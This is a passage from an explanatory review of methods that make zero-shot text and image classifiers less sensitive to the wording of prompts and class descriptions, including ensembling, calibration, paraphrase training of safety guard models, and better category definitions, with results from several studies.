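MACE beat the majority vote in 14 of the 21 comparisons, mostly by a few points or less. But on Yelp Full it scored only 7.4 with two of the three sets, while the majority vote scored about 34. A classifier that gave every review the same star rating would score 6.7 on five equally common classes, so MACE probably put nearly all the reviews in one class. The AG News results are no better than guessing, which would score about 25 on four equally common classes. Ranking the descriptions helps little there,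 because none of them seems to work.

Yang and colleagues tested a simpler agreement method, which picks the prompt whose predictions most often match the combined predictions of all the prompts. It was among the best methods on tasks where the answer options change with every question, but Yang and colleagues expect it to fail when many of the prompts are bad.

Anyone who has run every description on every text could use the ensemble. Picking one description saves work when it is chosen using only a sample of the texts. The agency could run 20 descriptions on 500 sentences and then use the chosen one for the other 99,500. That takes 109,500 runs, compared with 2 million for running all 20 descriptions on every sentence.

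### Weighting descriptions instead of choosing one

An intermediate option is to keep all the descriptions but weight some more heavily. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (Allingham, Ren and colleagues, 2023) did this for CLIP with a pool of 247 templates. The method first scored each template by confidence, measured as each image's similarity to its best-matching class, averaged over the images.

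On ImageNet, this ranked two templates about "a person" practising or using something highest, although most of the classes have little to do with people. The researchers suspect that words such as "person" get high similarities because they are common in CLIP's training data and people often appear in the background of the test images. A template that raises the similarity of every class by the same amount doesn't change any predictions, but it gets a higher confidence score.

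To correct for this, they subtracted the average similarity that each template and class had with other images, half from a web collection and half from the test set. They then turned the corrected scores into weights.

| Weights | Average accuracy, 16 datasets |
|---|---|
| Equal | 66.1% |
| From uncorrected confidence | 66.9% |
| From corrected confidence | 67.4% |
| Equal, CLIP's hand-picked templates for each dataset | 67.3% |

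The corrected weights needed no labels and slightly outperformed templates that people had tuned with labelled data. Most of the benefit came from giving less weight to templates meant for other datasets. On satellite images, for instance, the ten templates with the highest weights all mention satellites, and accuracy rose from 58.7% to 64.2%. On pets, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 86.8%, but the single template "A photo of {}." reached 87.7%. Equal weights were best on two datasets.

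Allingham and colleagues hoped the average score would predict which datasets their method works well on, but they found no significant relationship. They also tried dropping low-scoring templates, which raised the average accuracy to 67.7%. However, they set the cut-off by comparing measured accuracies, so that figure partly depends on labels.

One weight per template may also be too crude, because a template that ends in "a type of cat" suits some classes and not others. *CARPRT* (2026) therefore gives each template a separate weight for every class, using the model's own predictions on unlabelled images in place of labels. If those predictions consistently confuse two classes, adding more unlabelled images won't correct the weights.

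In *Beyond Heuristic Prompting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recalculate each description's weight for every image. GPT-4.1 first lists features that separate each class from similar ones, such as the flattened, T-shaped head of a hammerhead shark. The method joins these features in groups of three with "or" and keeps up to 50 combinations per class that differ from one another. For each class, it then finds the median similarity between the image and the descriptions, and gives less weight to descriptions whose similarity is far above or below that median.

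| How the 50 descriptions are combined | Average accuracy, 11 datasets |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 68.56% |
| More weight to the highest similarities | 68.61% |
| Median similarity | 68.88% |
| Descriptions far from the median removed | 69.07% |
| Liu and colleagues' weights | 69.25% |

Using confidence again added almost nothing, while reducing the influence of outliers added up to 0.7 points. The content of the descriptions mattered much more: a single template scored 63.5%, and the new descriptions with equal weights scored 68.6%. CuPL's GPT-3 sentences still did better than the new descriptions on aircraft (27.9% against 26.0%) and flowers (74.5% against 73.7%).

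It is not entirely clear what produced the last 0.4 points over the median. The published formula for the weight of a description with similarity S is

w = σ(−log((1 − ρ)/ρ) · k · |S − m| / MAD),

where σ is the logistic function, m is the median, MAD is the median distance from m, and ρ is the share of outliers, about 0.11 on average. With the paper's setting of k ≈ 100, a description just one tenth of a MAD from the median already gets a weight of practically zero. The formula as printed should therefore give almost the same result as the median, so the actual calculation may differ from it.

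Methods based on the median also assume that fewer than half of the descriptions are misleading. If most descriptions of a class mention a feature that a photograph doesn't show, the accurate ones become the outliers.

### Disagreement as a warning

In Weng, Li and Martin's tests, errors were more common on inputs where prompts disagreed, and the same approach works for photographs. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models*, classified each ImageNet photograph with the bare class names, with the first 40 of CLIP's templates, with the other 40, and with all 80. They flagged a photograph if any of these four predictions differed, or if mirroring the image changed the prediction.

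With bare class names, CLIP was right on 21.6% of the flagged photographs, compared with 64.2% of all photographs. The researchers' other results imply that about 21% of the images were flagged and that accuracy on the rest was about 75%. Checking only the flagged images by hand would find about 46% of all the errors, while checking the same number at random would find 21%.

Averaging all 80 templates raised accuracy on the flagged images to 41.1%, still far below accuracy on the other images. The warning is therefore useful even to someone who already uses an ensemble.

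Disagreement was also better than CLIP's own confidence at separating wrong predictions from correct ones. Ge and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It did about 70% of the time when the score was the highest similarity, and over 80% when it was consistency. One problem with raw similarity is that some classes score highly on almost any image. The class with the highest average similarity was the fruit "fig", perhaps because "fig." is a common abbreviation for "figure" in captions.

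*Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) found that language models were also significantly more accurate on texts where their answers were consistent. For GPT-4o mini, a measure based on the share of consistent answers correlated with accuracy at 0.86. When the researchers used this measure to choose between four models, they picked the most accurate one in 60% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In the other cases, the difference in accuracy was not significant. All four models are now dated, and choosing between models may be easier than choosing between wordings of one description.

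A flagged text may be ambiguous rather than misclassified. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that disagreement between prompts, like that between models and coders, was generally concentrated in texts that the coders themselves disagreed on, with Mistral as the main exception. If the agency has one person check the flagged sentences, that person's answers may be disputable too. Having two people label them independently would show which sentences have a clear answer and which call for a more precise definition of Company.

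## What else makes a classifier less sensitive to wording?

A user with only one description per class can still correct the model's scores, retrain the model or write a better description. These remedies require different amounts of data and different access to the model.

| Remedy | Extra data | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Null-input correction | None | Probabilities of the label words |
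| Prior matching | Unlabelled texts and the expected share of each class | Probabilities of the label words |
| Scoring later output positions | None | Probabilities at several positions |
| Training on class descriptions | A few short texts about each class | The model's weights |
| Training on paraphrases | Unlabelled texts and a model that paraphrases them | The model's weights |
| A better description | Knowledge of what belongs in each class | None beyond the text input |

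A remedy can raise accuracy even if rewording the descriptions still changes as many answers as before. Most of the studies below measure sensitivity by the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts, which misses changes in individual answers that leave overall accuracy the same.

### Correcting a preference for one label word

Gen-Z avoids comparing label words by scoring the text given each description. A user who does compare them can cancel a constant preference by giving each class c a fixed weight α_c:

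p̂(c | x) = α_c p(c | x) / Σ_k α_k p(k | x).

Liusie and colleagues used labelled data to find the near-perfect weights, but they also tested two ways of setting weights without labels.

Null-input correction runs the prompt once with an empty string in place of the text, then weights each class by 1 divided by the probability of its label word in that run. Suppose the news agency's prompt gives "Company" a probability of 8% and "Fruit" 2% when it contains no sentence. With the sentence "The apple harvest was poor", the probabilities are 12% and 6%, so the uncorrected answer is Company. But the sentence multiplied the probability of "Company" by 1.5 and that of "Fruit" by 3, so the corrected answer is Fruit.

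Prior matching uses a collection of unlabelled texts to find the weights that make the average predicted probability of each class equal to the share of texts the user expects in that class. For example, if the agency has four sentences and expects half of them to be about companies, dividing the odds of Company by 6 makes its average probability one half.

| Sentence about | Probability of Company, before | Probability of Company, after |
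|---|---|---|
| A bank's profits | 96% | 80% |
| A carmaker's new factory | 90% | 60% |
| An apple harvest | 80% | 40% |
| A banana recipe | 60% | 20% |
| Average | 81.5% | 50% |

Before the correction, the classifier labels all four sentences Company. Afterwards, it labels two Company and two Fruit.

The next table shows Liusie and colleagues' results for FLAN-T5 large. It gives the average accuracy over all combinations of prompt and label words, followed by the standard deviation in percentage points.

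| Dataset | No correction | Null input | Prior matching | Best weights, using labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 78.8% ± 14.0 | 89.1% ± 3.8 | 90.9% ± 1.6 | 91.2% ± 1.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 86.0% ± 13.8 | 95.0% ± 1.8 | 96.0% ± 0.8 | 96.1% ± 0.7 |
| Paraphrase detection (QQP) | 65.4% ± 14.0 | 77.4% ± 6.6 | 79.1% ± 2.4 | 82.3% ± 2.8 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 45.2% ± 13.7 | 75.2% ± 10.4 | 78.5% ± 9.3 | 79.4% ± 8.2 |

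On the two sets of reviews, prior matching did almost as well as the best weights and removed nearly all the sensitivity to wording. On SNLI, it raised accuracy by 33 points but reduced the standard deviation only from 13.7 to 9.3, so the choice of prompt and label words still mattered a lot. FLAN-T5's training included similar tasks, which may have made the right answers easier to recover.

Null-input correction was less effective with Llama-2-chat 7B. On SNLI, it raised accuracy from 35.1% to 37.9%, but the standard deviation also rose, from 2.7 to 5.4 points. The initial spread was low because nearly every combination did badly, with accuracy close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three classes. On QQP, the correction reached 51.8% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for the best weights. The model's answer to an empty prompt can therefore be a poor estimate of its preference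 on real texts.

### When some classes are more common than others

Liusie and colleagues applied both corrections on the assumption that all classes are equally common. Their derivation also covers unequal classes, for which the weight should be proportional to

α_c ∝ (true share of class c) / (base rate of its label word),

but none of their experiments varies the shares.

Prior matching can make a good classifier much less accurate if the assumed class shares are wrong. Suppose 90 of the agency's 100 sentences are about companies and the classifier labels all 100 correctly. It gives Company a probability of 98% on 45 of the company sentences, 85% on the other 45, and 5% on the ten about fruit. If the agency assumes equal shares, prior matching must lower the average probability of Company from 83% to 50%. The 98% sentences fall to 80% and stay correct, but the 85% sentences fall to 31%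 and become Fruit. Accuracy drops from 100% to 55%. Every answer would stay correct if the agency used the true shares of 90% and 10%.

Prior matching is also a bad way for the agency to estimate what share of its sentences are about companies, because the average probability will equal whatever share the agency assumed. This problem is less severe with null-input correction, which doesn't force the predictions to match a target. But the equal-frequency version still doesn't account for the possibility that one class is more common.

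### Scoring later positions in the output

A language model classifier usually compares how probable each label word is as the next token, which makes it sensitive to the last words of the prompt. *Beyond the Next Token* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that ending a prompt with "It is a" favours "tree", while ending it with "It is an" favours "insect". The next token may also be an uninformative word such as "so" or "very", with the class name following later.

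The method adds a row of meaningless placeholder tokens after the prompt. In a single run, the model produces probabilities for the token after each placeholder, which roughly estimate what it would write several tokens later. For the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, the method uses the probabilities at one later position, which depends on the length of the input. For the 70-billion-parameter version, it takes a vote over a range of positions and adds a correction based on meaningless input.

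Qian and colleagues tested over 30 prompts on each of seven datasets of reviews, news, encyclopedia entries, questions and emotions.

| Model | Scoring | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | Next token | 56.5% | 10.2 points |
| LLaMA 2 13B | Next token, corrected with an empty string | 62.2% | 9.0 points |
| LLaMA 2 13B | Later position | 68.7% | 0.9 points |
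| LLaMA 2 70B | Next token | 53.3% | 9.0 points |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Next token, corrected with an empty string | 55.8% | 9.1 points |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Later positions | 67.5% | 6.0 points |

Accuracy rose by a similar amount in both models, but only the smaller one became almost insensitive to wording. In the larger model, the standard deviation increased on two datasets, from 4.7 to 6.4 points on Amazon reviews and from 6.1 to 8.4 on film reviews, although accuracy rose by at least 13 points on both.

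The empty-string correction raised accuracy here too, but it hardly affected the spread. This may be because Qian and colleagues varied only the prompts, while Liusie and colleagues also varied the label words, whose base rates the correction is meant to cancel.

With the new scoring, LLaMA 2 13B did about as well without a prompt. Its accuracy on news topics was 80.3%, compared with 80.5% with the written prompts. That is convenient when the prompt contains only a generic instruction, but it could be a problem when the prompt contains a definition, because a method that makes answers depend less on the prompt might also weaken the definition's effect. Qian and colleagues didn't test definitions.

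### Training on texts that describe the classes

In *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel (2023) fine-tuned the text encoder RoBERTa on short texts about the classes themselves. For most topics, they used six texts: the class name, three related terms, a dictionary definition and the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article. The texts for Sports include the word "racing". For sentiment, they used words such as "awful" and sentences such as "It was terrible."

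To train RoBERTa to classify these texts, the researchers put each one into a template with a blank, which the model learns to fill with the right label word. The method needs no texts from the user's task. The researchers chose the learning rate and the number of training steps using four labelled topics from a separate dataset, then used the same settings everywhere.

Across nine datasets and 14 templates, average accuracy rose from 54.7% to 72.2% for the smaller RoBERTa model and from 58.8% to 77.7% for the larger. The spread across templates also fell on every dataset, but by very different amounts, as these results for the smaller model show.

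| Dataset | Accuracy, before → after | Standard deviation across templates, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 62.7% → 77.4% | 7.4 → 5.0 points |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 54.6% → 79.5% | 18.9 → 4.5 points |
| Amazon reviews | 64.0% → 88.6% | 10.3 → 1.3 points |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 69.9% → 86.9% | 13.2 → 1.8 points |

In another test, Gao and colleagues gave the classes random or deliberately mismatched label words before training. Accuracy fell slightly but stayed far above the untrained model's accuracy with sensible words. Training can therefore teach a model what a label means even if the label word suggests something else.

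These experiments don't show the effect of rewording the descriptions used for training. The descriptions of the AG News class World were clearly unsuitable, because the class means international news and neither the dictionary definition nor the Wikipedia sentence covers that sense. The researchers kept both texts to reflect realistic use. A better description of World might have produced a noticeably different classifier, so the method may move some of the sensitivity from the template to the training texts.

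### Training safety classifiers on paraphrases

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) directly trains classifiers to give consistent answers. It studies guard models, which judge whether a chatbot's response is safe. One model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

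The method uses a small language model to paraphrase each response and discard paraphrases that change the meaning. The guard model then scores the whole set. Training moves these scores towards one common target, without human labels.

Using the mean score as the target greatly reduced flips, but it also raised scores, so the guard models called more responses safe and became less accurate. For the three larger models, no response was left in the "confidently unsafe" range. Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a target that depends on how the scores are distributed. The target is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few score much less safe, and the 40th otherwise.

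| Guard model | Flip measure, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |

The flip measure is the plain average of three shares, one each for responses that the model first scored as confidently unsafe, ambiguous or confidently safe. Each share is the percentage of responses in that group for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. For LLaMA Guard 8B, the shares were 50%, 83% and 0.25%, and the published average was 44.5%. The average ignores the size of the groups, so if most responses were confidently safe, far fewer than 44.5% of all responses flipped.

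The paper also reports fewer flips in the ambiguous range after the softmax temperature was adjusted. But adjusting the temperature doesn't change any verdict, so it can only move responses from one range to another.

Some of the training pairs probably weren't paraphrases. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs the filtering model accepted were close enough in meaning. A strict confidence cut-off raised this to 92%, but the model then accepted only 6.5% of the matching pairs. One of the paper's examples pairs "Don't let anyone in." with "Prevent any unauthorized access.", but the second sentence still allows authorised people in.

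The gains also carried over unevenly to unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. ShieldGemma 9B flipped less often in all three ranges. Granite Guardian 8B flipped more often on ambiguous responses (72% instead of 69%) and on confidently safe ones (27% instead of 19%).

Pinneri and Louizos reworded only the responses, so none of this is evidence that the method reduces sensitivity to the wording of class descriptions. A guard model could give consistent verdicts on reworded responses and still change them when someone rewords its policy. One could instead train the model to give the same verdict when the policy is paraphrased, but it could learn to do that by ignoring the policy. The training would therefore also need policies with different rules, and verdicts that change with them.

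### Choosing keywords that separate the classes

Better descriptions can raise accuracy without any change to the model. According to Picco and colleagues, Aly and colleagues found that the quality of a description affects how well a model transfers what it has learned to new classes. But it isn't always obvious what a better description should contain.

Yano, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024), in *Relevance, Diversity, and Exclusivity*, looked for keywords to add to a class name. A language model writes 20 short texts about each class, and the most frequent phrases become candidates. The method then picks keywords one at a time, giving each candidate v for class c the score

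⅓ [s(v, c) − max s(v, keywords already chosen for c) − max s(v, keywords of other classes)],

where s measures the similarity between two phrases. The first term favours keywords close to the class name, the second avoids near-duplicates, and the third avoids keywords that also fit another class. "Apple" would be a poor keyword for the agency's class Fruit, for example, because it also fits Company.

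With five keywords per class, average accuracy over five datasets rose from 54.8% to 63.3% for OPT 6.7B but only from 58.4% to 60.1% for OpenLLaMA 7B. OpenLLaMA lost 3.8 points on news topics and 8.2 on Yahoo questions. On the news dataset, it gave the politics keywords high scores even for unrelated texts, and even after a null-input correction. Adding keywords can therefore also increase label-word bias.

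The three terms were not all useful in every case. With OPT, using only similarity to the class name gave an average accuracy of 62.1%, just 1.2 points below the full method, and it did better on news topics (84.2% against 79.7%). Avoiding overlap between classes helped most with sentiment, where opposites such as "great" and "terrible" can get similar keywords. Yano and colleagues measured accuracy with fixed templates, so the results don't show whether keywords reduce sensitivity to wording.

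### Dictionary definitions and definitions that fit the data

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), an audit of a dataset of scanned documents, compared bare category names with dictionary definitions and with definitions fitted to the data. The dataset contains 400,000 pages from the American tobacco industry in 16 categories. Its creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach worked out what each one actually contains. Their definition of "budget" includes campaign contribution requests and cheque stubs, while the dictionary definition describes only an estimate of future income and expenses.

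Four language models classified 38,377 test pages and 1,001 pages from other sources based on their text. The table gives their accuracy with class names only, with fitted definitions, and with dictionary definitions, in that order.

| Model | RVL-CDIP | Pages from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6% / 73.8% / 67.8% | 87.8% / 88.3% / 86.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.6% / 70.6% / 64.8% | 84.3% / 83.2% / 82.3% |
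| Qwen 3 32B | 62.3% / 63.6% / 58.6% | 85.4% / 81.6% / 81.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0% / 54.6% / 55.1% | 78.2% / 76.4% / 68.3% |

On RVL-CDIP, fitted definitions raised the accuracy of the first two models by about 6 points, while dictionary definitions made almost no difference. This suggests that the gain came from information about the categories rather than from the longer prompt. On the other pages, fitted definitions brought no significant gain, and Qwen lost 3.8 points. With only 1,001 pages, the comparison could easily have missed a gain of about a point for Maverick.

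About 10.5% of RVL-CDIP's labels are wrong. Fitted definitions still raised Maverick's accuracy by 7.1 points with corrected labels, so the gain doesn't come only from reproducing those errors. However, the researchers examined thousands of labelled pages to write their criteria, and a zero-shot user doesn't normally have that information.

The agency has the advantage of deciding for itself what counts as Company, so it can state whether the class includes charities or football clubs, which a model can't learn from a dictionary. It also helps to define neighbouring classes together. Cheques appeared among both budgets and invoices, so Larson and Leach compared how common they were in each and assigned them to budgets. But their prompt lists quotations and estimates under invoices, while their final criteria put them under budgets, so even a very careful review can miss an inconsistency.

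Descriptions also affect how often a model rejects documents that fit no class. When the researchers added a "none of the above" option and tested 2,909 documents from outside the 16 categories, gpt-oss-20b rejected 37% with class names only, 52% with fitted definitions and 59% with dictionary definitions. Qwen rejected 62%, 51% and 64%, respectively. The study didn't measure how often the models wrongly rejected documents that did belong to a category, so a higher rejection rate isn't necessarily better.

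On RVL-CDIP, replacing bare names with dictionary definitions raised Maverick's accuracy by only 0.16 points but changed at least 6.1% of its answers, with 1,207 pages going from wrong to right and 1,147 from right to wrong. Larson and Leach tested only one wording of each kind of definition, so it is still unknown whether a fitted definition makes a model less sensitive to paraphrase.
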